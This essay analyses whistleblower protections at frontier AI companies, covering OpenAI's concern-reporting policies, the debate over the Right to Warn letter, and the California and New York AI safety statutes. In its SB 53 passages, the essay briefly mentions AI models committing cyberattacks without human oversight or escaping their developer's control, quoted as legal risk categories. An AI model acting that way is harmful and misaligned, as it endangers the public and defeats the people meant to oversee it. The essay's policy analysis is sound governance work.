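- Did OpenAI's contracts and reporting channels change in ways that staff can enforce? If the company merely waited out the pressure, it should have kept other means of penalising critics, such as excluding them from tender offers.
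- Does the law now protect an employee who warns of a serious danger when nobody has broken a law? The broader SB 1047 clause would have done so, but Newsom vetoed it.
- Did the public learn more about OpenAI's safety work? If the change was lasting, useful information should have kept coming out after 2024, including facts the company would have preferred to withhold.
- Did later critics fare better than those of 2024? The hardest cases are the most recent ones, above all the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026.

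## The case for confidentiality and internal reporting

Soon after the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, told its signatories on X that they were making a serious error. *OpenAI #8*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reproduces much of his reply. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form and that public discussion of AGI risk was critically important. He objected to the letter's request for a promise not to punish staff who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. He thought this promise would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", and would have preferred that the letter ask only for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

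The charge was partly fair. The letter asked staff to try an adequate anonymous process first, but OpenAI had none that met the letter's description, so OpenAI staff could have gone straight to the public under its terms.

Achiam was giving his own opinion. In its official reply, reported by TIME, OpenAI did not attack the letter and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society.

### Secrets that could help rivals or attackers

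Achiam warned that disclosing an AI company's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive. A description of a training method could help a competitor or a foreign state catch up. Details of a gap in a model's safeguards could help an attacker exploit it before the company fixes it. OpenAI (2026) cites national security as its reason for forbidding current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

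Some of OpenAI's critics also fear that its secrets will get out. Aschenbrenner and Saunders both complained that the company did too little to protect its models from theft.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders replies by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. Trade secrets and other intellectual property concern how a company's AI and software work, and would help another organisation copy them. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. He imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who revealed this would embarrass the company without disclosing anything about its technology to rivals.

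Saunders's definitions address the worry about rivals better than the worry about attackers. They sort information by its commercial value, and a flaw in a model's safeguards may have none. An unrepaired flaw could therefore count as merely confidential, although publishing it would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. A workable rule would need a separate exception for details that help people cause harm.

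OpenAI's restrictions are broader than its statement about trade secrets suggests. Its policy on raising concerns lists any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including leaks to the media, as possible misconduct.

In his essay on the AGI race, Saunders argues that the risk of information "leaking to enemies" should not be enough to settle the argument in favor of people who want to keep dangerous decisions within a small circle. He says anyone who cites that risk should at least be able to describe a specific threat, based on current intelligence.

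### Trust between colleagues

Achiam's other main argument was that safety researchers learn about risky launches because product staff invite them to meetings and speak frankly there. If product staff fear that a researcher will publish what they say, they will stop inviting the researcher, who will then hear about problems too late to fix them. Achiam called the letter "a massive crack" in the foundation of trust that safety work needed.

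He also thought the signatories were endangering a freedom they already had. He wrote that company leaders had let staff talk publicly about the chance of an AI catastrophe, on the one condition that they did not share confidential information.

OpenAI's exit agreements had forbidden departing staff to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information, so it was too generous to say that OpenAI required them only to keep its secrets. Mowshowitz doubted that secrecy was the only condition for current staff either, because they did not behave in public as if they could express views close to his own.

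Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, responded to the point about meetings from her own experience. Colleagues had included her in launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example shows that product staff will accept a colleague who raises objections in a meeting. It is weaker evidence that they will accept one who might later publish what people said there, which was a large part of Achiam's worry.

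OpenAI made the trust argument again in October 2026. As Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said its work required "a high degree of trust", while the researchers feared that its statements about their dismissals would discourage open disagreement. Companies, like employees, can also damage trust, because staff who expect punishment for an awkward question will stop speaking frankly.

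### What one employee can see

OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary working discussions because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor". An engineer may see a failed test without knowing that another team has since added a safeguard or executives have postponed the launch. The company also tells staff that if colleagues reached a decision in good faith after informed debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

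Employees who see only part of the evidence have good reason to ask questions before raising an alarm. Their partial view is a weaker reason to keep the answers inside the company, since an outside body with enough access could also collect the missing evidence. Whistleblower laws don't require employees to see everything either. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, requires only reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

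Executives may know more than the engineer and still judge badly. Saunders argues that people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe struggle to think critically about what could go wrong. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in risky decisions. Altman accepts a similar point about products. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), he thinks releasing AI to the public early is the safest route because problems come to light and can be fixed sooner.

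### Alarms that nobody can check

Some observers who had no stake in OpenAI's secrets also criticised the letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect "jaw-dropping allegations". It found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times, about the launch of a new GPT-4 version in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Some employees thought Microsoft had not tested it properly first, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer expected people to read their existing beliefs about AI risk into the letter. *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University, objected that the former employees were worried about "a piece of paper they signed" instead of warning people about the dangers of AI.

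Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements had stopped the signatories from saying more. Achiam's narrower proposal, which would have let staff discuss risks as long as they revealed nothing confidential, would not have solved this problem, because the facts an outsider would need to check a warning are often confidential. Staff who followed the rules would often have been limited to general warnings, which would persuade few people who did not already agree. Anyone who criticizes employees both for vague warnings and for revealing confidential information needs to offer them someone who can hear the details and keep them secret.

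A public warning can also change politics before anyone has checked it, and a mistaken warning could spread as far as an accurate one. In September 2026, Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted a letter on X. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation.

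### Rival employers and old grievances

People who leave may have their own reasons to criticise OpenAI. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, which benefits when customers and recruits think less of OpenAI. Aschenbrenner had lost his job. The public can seldom tell how much such interests have influenced a warning, whereas a former colleague may know the history behind it.

But many critics had financial reasons to keep quiet. Saunders told TIME that he might lose access to vested equity worth millions of dollars for giving an interview. Current staff also have a financial interest, because their equity is worth more when OpenAI looks safe. Neel Nanda signed the letter although he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employer. He said he particularly wanted to show that it was not just about OpenAI. A critic's motives matter much less when documents can settle a claim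 than when it rests on the critic's word.

### Complaints about the people in charge

Internal reporting works only if someone inside the company can act against the people responsible. TIME pointed out that Achiam's argument depended in part on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly. Saunders told the magazine that Altman seemed to need a seat on every group that might oversee him, including the board and its safety committee.

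In Altman's defense, OpenAI's directors could point to the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of the events behind his dismissal, which concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Two new directors had also described him as "highly forthcoming". Even if they were right about Altman, an employee with a complaint about him would have had to take it to a board on which he sat. Saunders thought that with proper oversight, it would not matter who the chief executive was.

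Saunders gives an example from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leo Szilard and other scientists petitioned President Truman to let Japan accept or refuse terms of surrender before the United States used the atomic bomb. They sent the petition through official channels, and it never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

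A company can reduce the conflict of interest by sending complaints about executives to independent directors or outside investigators. It can also let staff report concerns outside the company. In the January 2026 version of its policy, OpenAI tells staff they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company first. On paper, OpenAI and its critics now agree that staff may go to a regulator, but they still disagree about whether staff may go to the public.

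### Disclosure in stages

Saunders matches each kind of information to the people who may hear it.

| Information | Who may hear it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone | None |
| Confidential information about a risk, without trade secrets | Anyone | The employee protects the company's intellectual property |
| Any confidential information about a risk | The board, regulators and an independent organisation | The employee can report anonymously to all of them at once |
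| Any confidential information about a risk | The public | The other processes have failed, and the employee reveals as little as possible |

Reporting to all three bodies at once prevents the company from burying a complaint. Saunders's example of a bad hotline is one that goes to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and may want to keep an embarrassing problem quiet. An independent organisation could also say publicly, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. Someone with relevant expertise and no stake in the company would then have seen the evidence, even though the public had not.

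For the last stage, Saunders imagines a company that promises to respond within 30 days. An employee called Eve reports a concern, hears nothing by the deadline and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. He would not defend her if she instead ignored the process and posted an angry message containing intellectual property.

The deadline helps if a company never answers. But a company could still refuse on the 29th day, and Eve would have to decide for herself whether the process had failed. European law has a similar sequence. OpenAI tells its staff in Europe that the law may protect people who go public if a report has not led to appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or that the authorities would expose them to retaliation. However, this protection covers only possible breaches of EU law.

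Mowshowitz took a position between Achiam and the signatories. He supported the letter's other requests but thought the promise about confidential information went too far, partly because no company could credibly promise not to retaliate against someone who published its secrets. In an extreme case, he wrote, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. He thought it reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist that employee. His approach would discourage frivolous leaks, but the public would hear only from people willing to lose their jobs. The exit agreements had already shown that few people will take a large personal risk to keep their freedom to speak.

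### Telling a regulator instead of the public

Most of the arguments for confidentiality lose much of their force when the employee goes to a competent regulator.

| Argument | Against a public warning | Against a report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked details help rivals or attackers | Strong if the warning includes technical details | Weak if the regulator can keep secrets |
| Colleagues need to speak in private | Strong | Moderate, since they may also be wary of someone who reports to the government |
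| One employee sees part of the evidence | Strong until the company has had a chance to answer | Weak if the regulator can demand the rest |
| Nobody can check a vague alarm | Strong | Weak, since the employee can give details in confidence |
| The critic may have a grievance or a rival employer | Moderate | Weak if the regulator can test the claim |

The weak ratings depend on there being a regulator with technical experts, secure systems and the power to demand documents. The United States had no such agency for AI in June 2024. Saunders would let an independent organisation take the regulator's place where no regulator has the expertise, but it would need the company's cooperation to see the rest of the evidence.

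People who want warnings to go to government therefore have a reason to support building an agency that can handle them. Saunders accuses Anthropic of working against this. Anthropic persuaded California's legislators to remove a proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, arguing that its mandate was too vague. Saunders thought the division could have recruited people who understood the technology, although it would only have advised the state's Attorney General.

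### A safety test cut short

Suppose a company has publicly promised four weeks of testing for biological weapons risks before each launch. A researcher hears from a colleague that the testers have had only one week with the new model, which the company will launch in ten days. This hypothetical case resembles OpenAI's one-week review of GPT-4o, which an unnamed representative conceded was "just not the best way to do it", according to a news story that techyes republished. When Jacob Hilton defended the letter, he warned of a similar case, in which safety teams are given too little time and might have nobody to turn to except the company.

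Someone who shared Achiam's view would tell the researcher to ask the head of testing first, because the testers may have automated most of the work, or another team may have done three weeks of it earlier. In either case, a public post would raise a false alarm and betray the colleague who mentioned the schedule. If the answer is poor, on this view the researcher should use the hotline and then go to a regulator, but should not tell the public.

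Under Saunders's approach, the researcher would send the concern to the board, a regulator and an independent organisation at the same time. A 30-day wait would be useless with the launch ten days away. But under his distinctions the researcher could say publicly, without waiting, that the company had promised four weeks of testing and allowed one. That statement contains no method, result or flaw that a rival or an attacker could use, and the company could refute it by publishing the dates. The researcher would have to keep any test results that revealed trade secrets confidential unless the other routes failed.

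The two sides disagree about a single sentence, which Achiam's rule forbids because the schedule is confidential. The sentence would hardly help attackers, but the colleague might never confide in the researcher again, and the researcher could be wrong about the missing three weeks. The researcher would probably do best to ask the company for an answer before the launch, alert the outside bodies the same day, and, if no answer comes, publish only that the test was shortened.

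## Whether OpenAI's agreements and reporting channels changed

OpenAI's written rules have improved a good deal since May 2024. The company removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and replaced it with a much fuller one in January 2026. A current employee who thinks a model is dangerous now has a clear way to report it to the company's compliance team or to a government agency. The new rules do much less for former employees, or for anyone who wants to warn the public.

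### The 2024 policy

The first Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2024) published allowed employees and contractors to report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the anonymous Integrity Line. OpenAI promised not to retaliate against people who reported in good faith, even if they were wrong. It also barred staff from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously.

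A safety problem counted as misconduct only if someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI treated objections to its "research and product roadmap or launches" as complaints about business decisions and referred them to the teams in charge of the subject. A complaint about a rushed launch could therefore go to the people rushing it. Many of the departing researchers' objections that year, such as those about the company's priorities and Superalignment's shortage of chips, would also have been referred to the teams in charge.

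### The 2026 policy

The policy OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January 2026 has a separate category for AI safety. Employees may report any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, gaps in the launch process and new risks from more capable models. Employees don't need to believe that anyone has broken a law, so for reports inside the company, the policy closes the gap in whistleblower law that the Right to Warn signatories complained about.

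But OpenAI handles a safety concern less formally than an allegation of misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
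| Stated deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, and normally an update within 30 days | None, though Compliance tells the employee when the review ends |
| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

In the earlier hypothetical, a researcher learns ten days before a launch that a promised four-week test for biological weapons risks lasted only one week. If someone had intentionally broken OpenAI's safety policies, Compliance could investigate that as misconduct. Otherwise, it would review whether the right executives had decided to launch and had known enough when they did. If they had known about the short test and chosen to go ahead, the review could end without anyone judging whether one week was enough. Compliance could refer the matter to the board's committee,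 but the researcher could not require it to do so, and the review would not have to finish before the launch.

The hotline lets OpenAI exchange messages with an anonymous employee, and the company tells staff that it cannot get the metadata that would identify them. The new policy omits the 2024 rule against trying to identify anonymous reporters. That rule addressed a risk that remains even when metadata is hidden, because the details of a complaint can show who wrote it in a small team.

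OpenAI forbids retaliation, which it defines to include dismissal, demotion, harassment and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. "Honest feedback or performance management" does not count. An employer needs some such exception because raising a concern does not excuse bad work, but most retaliation disputes are about whether the employer was punishing the concern or responding to bad work. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, they said it had punished them for being outspoken, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

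### Regulators, journalists and outside evaluators

OpenAI is clearest about reports to government, which staff may make to Congress as well as to agencies. It directs them to the California Attorney General's hotline to report breaches of SB 53 and "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

Outside the European Union, the policy doesn't protect employees who go to the press. It also classes taking documents from OpenAI's computer systems as theft, unless the law protects the employee. An employee who wants to support a warning with evidence therefore needs legal advice before copying anything.

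The policy does not mention outside evaluators such as METR. The "outside authorities" that staff may report to are all public bodies. If an employee privately told an evaluator that OpenAI had given it misleading test results, the policy's promise about outside reporting would not cover that conversation.

OpenAI's policy also appears not to explicitly cover misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. The company did not select them when asked which concerns the policy explicitly covered, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic and Meta, the only other companies that answered the question, did select them.

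One of OpenAI's survey answers went further than its policy. The institute asked whether the company protected staff who turned to outsiders, including regulators and accredited journalists, when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "full" protection, but its added note mentioned only government agencies. The policy supports only that narrower claim.

### Who can enforce the promises

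AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the 2024 policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical, and called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so it is unclear how much they influenced the new policy.

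AIWI's remaining objections are mostly about the company's power over its employees. American employers can usually dismiss staff at will, and AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly grants them. OpenAI's policy does not explicitly grant any. An employee dismissed for using the hotline would probably have to rely on a statute. Even then, an employee who had reported only to the company might not be protected, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

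The policy also doesn't give employees a right of appeal or a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. If so, OpenAI could easily strengthen the policy by adding these powers to it.

AIWI also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is weak evidence against using hotlines. Most whistleblowers try their employer first, so people who reported internally would make up most of the cases even if internal reports were no riskier than others.

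### Exit terms and equity since May 2024

Two years after OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, it told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that its employment, separation and settlement agreements contained no non-disparagement clauses, except where a person had agreed to a mutual one. The exception from May 2024 therefore still applies, and OpenAI did not say how many people it covers.

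OpenAI also acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses "could impact some forms of public disclosure", though not reports made internally or to regulators. A former researcher can now call OpenAI careless without breaking the standard agreement, but may not be able to publish the internal information that would support the criticism. The institute did not verify companies' survey answers, so this account of the contracts comes only from OpenAI.

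The old exit agreements put departing employees' equity at risk. That equity has been ordinary stock since the October 2025 restructuring. In April 2025 OpenAI also cut the time new staff must work before any equity vests from 12 months to six, and in December it removed the wait entirely, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). An executive told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. The change should also help new employees who raise awkward concerns, because someone dismissed after three months can now leave with some equity.

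Neither change guarantees that a critic of OpenAI can sell their equity. A private company can restrict sales of ordinary stock too, and in 2024 OpenAI did not answer the senators' question about excluding critics from tender offers. OpenAI told the institute that the 2026 policy's ban on retaliation covers cuts in pay and benefits. Outside the EU, however, the policy protects only people who currently work for the company, so a former employee shut out of a sale after criticising OpenAI in public could not rely on it.

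A stock market listing would help former staff more, because they could normally sell their shares on the open market once any initial restrictions expired. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) linked the executive departures in August 2026 to preparations for a listing.

### The four commitments compared with OpenAI's rules

| What *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for | What OpenAI offers | What is missing | Result |
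|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no interference with vested benefits | No ban in the standard exit papers, and a promise not to cancel vested equity | Mutual agreements still ban criticism, and critics have no firm assurance about share sales | Partly met |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | An anonymous hotline, and freedom to contact regulators | Compliance decides what reaches the board, no independent expert body receives reports, and former staff have no clear place in the policy | Partly met |
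| Freedom to raise concerns with the public and those three bodies, while protecting trade secrets | Freedom to report to regulators and to criticise on the basis of public facts | Staff may not publish confidential facts, even if they contain no trade secrets | Partly met |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes fail | A description of the limited protection in EU law | Any equivalent promise to staff elsewhere | Not met |

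The hotline comes close to meeting the second request. According to the Future of Life Institute, an outside provider operates it for OpenAI, which makes the promise of anonymity more believable. But the signatories wanted staff to be able to verify their anonymity, and under the policy staff have to trust what the company says about the metadata.

OpenAI has moved least on the request to allow publication of confidential information. Even Mowshowitz, who supported the other requests, thought this one went too far, so OpenAI's refusal is weaker evidence of bad faith than its silence about share sales. The company could give an assurance about those sales without revealing anything.

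### How other companies compare

When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) began a campaign in July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI rated that had published its policy. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

AIWI rates companies' openness about their whistleblowing policies on three levels: Level 0 for disclosing that a policy exists, Level 1 for publishing it, and Level 2 for publishing evidence of how the system works. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, lists only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2. The page is out of date on Anthropic, which has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. Anthropic's broader whistleblowing policy remains internal.

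AIWI rates only openness, while the Future of Life Institute also rates content. For its July 2026 index, the institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from international whistleblowing standards, with some additions for AI. The criteria cover reporting channels, protections, investigations, oversight of the system, and AI safety. A panel of seven experts separately graded each company's governance, including its corporate structure and its record with whistleblowers.

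| Company | Whistleblowing policy public? | Policy quality, out of 10 | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | C− |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | Only its harassment policy | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | D− |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | F |
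| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | F |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although the 2026 policy provides for it. It also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. Swapping these two scores would leave the average at 5.4. Google's score is based on a survey response about a policy that outsiders cannot read. The two ratings are also not fully independent, because AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality.

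It is also hard to tell from the scores how much OpenAI has improved over time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored OpenAI's policy at 3.56, the highest of seven companies, compared with 8.35 for the international standard ISO 37002. The institute raised OpenAI's score to 4.8 in its winter edition, although the three-page policy had not changed, so the rise must reflect new evidence or different scoring. The later 13-page rewrite of the policy raised the score by only another 0.6.

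### What a published policy can prove

A published policy proves what a company has promised. Applicants can read it before taking a job, lawyers can quote it, and outsiders can notice when a protection disappears, as happened with the rule against identifying people who report anonymously.

A written policy does not prove that a company keeps its promises. Meta scored 4.7 for its policy while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The evidence for the 2026 index ended on 3 June, before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. AIWI had praised OpenAI's policy in January. By October, its founder was arguing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that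 the dismissals exposed the risks of self-regulation.

A policy also does little if staff do not know about it or trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, rather than dismissal. AIWI does not give figures for OpenAI, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues.

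Usage figures would test these suspicions. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many are anonymous, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of the people who file reports later leave the company. The number of reports means little alone, because a high number may be a sign that employees trust the channel and a low one may be a reason to worry. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, in which firms with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and serious lawsuits.

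For OpenAI, the most useful figures would be how many safety concerns reached the board's committee, how many changed or delayed a launch, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later. Warren and Trahan asked for some of these figures in August 2024. Other companies already publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% did so, most of them in their annual reports.

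## Whether the law now protects a warning about a danger that breaks no law

Unlike OpenAI's own policy, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes, a statute gives employees rights that a court can enforce. In early 2024, most warnings about dangers that broke no law were unprotected. Legislators have since made more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal, so the older statutes now cover reports about them, and California has also protected some warnings about dangers that break no law.

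California law now forbids a company to punish a safety researcher for warning the state's Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, even if the danger breaks no law. A colleague in a different job may not have the same protection. None of the new American laws protects someone who gives such a warning to an outside evaluator or a journalist.

### The protections in SB 1047

The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected more people than the California law that followed it. Under the text that reached Newsom, an employee's warning about a lawful danger could concern any AI model, not only the expensive ones that the rest of the bill regulated. Contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks counted as employees, and so did corporate officers.

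The bill would also have let the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if they thought this would serve the public interest, after removing confidential information and anything that could endanger the public. An employee's warning could therefore have reached the public without the employee leaking anything.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. He did not mention whistleblowers.

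### Violations of SB 53 that any employee can report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

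A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because these are legal duties, California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a violation to the government or to a superior.

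Under SB 53, an employee who reports that a company has breached its own safety policy is now usually reporting a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's major success.

In the earlier hypothetical, a company promises four weeks of testing for biological weapons risks but allows only one. If the promise is in the company's published framework, any employee can now report the short test to the state as a violation. If the promise appears only in a blog post, cutting the test short might not break SB 53. Telling the public afterwards that the test had lasted four weeks could break the law, unless the company said so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

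### Dangers that break no law

SB 53 also protects some reports when the company has broken no law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by scale and cause. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

There must be a risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

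Some invented examples show where these limits fall:

| Danger from the model | Does SB 53 protect a report if no one has broken a law? |
|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a pathogen that could kill hundreds of people in one release | Yes |
| A cyberattack by the model, without human oversight, that could destroy $2 billion of property | Yes |
| The same cyberattack, directed by a human criminal | No, because a person is in charge of it |
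| Expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could injure at most 50 people | No, because the harm must affect more than 50 |
| Hundreds of deaths among users over several months, each in a separate incident | Probably not, because no single incident would be large enough |

The Institute for Law & AI found no precedent in other states' laws on reporting dangers for the threshold of more than 50 casualties. It fears that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, because the harm a new AI system might cause is extremely hard to estimate. The "reasonable cause" standard makes this less of a problem, since employees don't have to prove their estimate right. But someone deciding whether to risk their job would still need a lawyer's opinion on what a court would consider reasonable.

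### Who counts as a covered employee

Only a "covered employee" can use this second form of protection. SB 53 defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a loss of control of a model and harm from the theft of its weights.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that a court reading the definition broadly might include anyone who works on information security, while a court reading it narrowly might include only the team that handles catastrophic risks. A biological risk tester would qualify under either reading. It is much less clear that a governance researcher such as Daniel Kokotajlo, or a product engineer who happened to see an alarming test result, would qualify.

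Specialists' reports are likely to be better informed, which is one advantage of limiting the protection to them. But an employee who learns that executives have ignored a specialist's warning may work in another department.

Earlier drafts of the bill were broader, covering any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue that certain contractors still qualify. The argument would be stronger for someone who worked full-time for one company for a long time, but legislators' decision to remove contractors would weaken it.

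SB 53 also does not mention former employees, who made most of the public criticisms of OpenAI in 2024. A researcher who wants to be sure of protection should therefore report before resigning.

### Recipients and contracts

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline accepts these reports. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients.

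Frontier developers may not make or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. This rule would probably have changed little in OpenAI's exit agreements, which already let people report to government agencies. The agreements mainly forbade public criticism, which SB 53 does not protect.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that a report is not shared with an officer or director accused in it.

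These duties go beyond OpenAI's 2026 policy, which sets no deadlines for AI safety concerns and lets the compliance team decide which ones reach the board. But a monthly update would come too late for a researcher worried about a launch in ten days.

Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is a stricter standard. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

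### Suing over retaliation

Suppose a company dismisses a covered employee three weeks after the employee makes a report, and blames poor performance. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Shifting the burden of proof to the company helps the employee a great deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

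A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, such as reinstating the employee, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal, and an employee who wins the case can recover legal fees.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, an employee's lawsuit is a much more serious threat than the fine.

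### What happens after a report

The first official information on how employees are using the law is due in 2027. From 1 January that year, the Attorney General must send the governor and the Legislature an annual report with combined, anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. SB 53 exempts the employ
reports from California's public records law, so an employee could have complained about OpenAI in 2026 without the public finding out.

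The Attorney General may pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. It also thinks the state needs to hire experts who can assess these risks. Until then, the state may do nothing about a lawful danger, even though a covered employee can report it without losing their job.

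### New York's missing section

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no whistleblower protections. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, as first introduced, had a section on the "protections, rights and obligations of employees". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December, no longer had it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly traces the removal to an amendment made before the signing. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, mistakenly attributes it to the amendments of March 2026.

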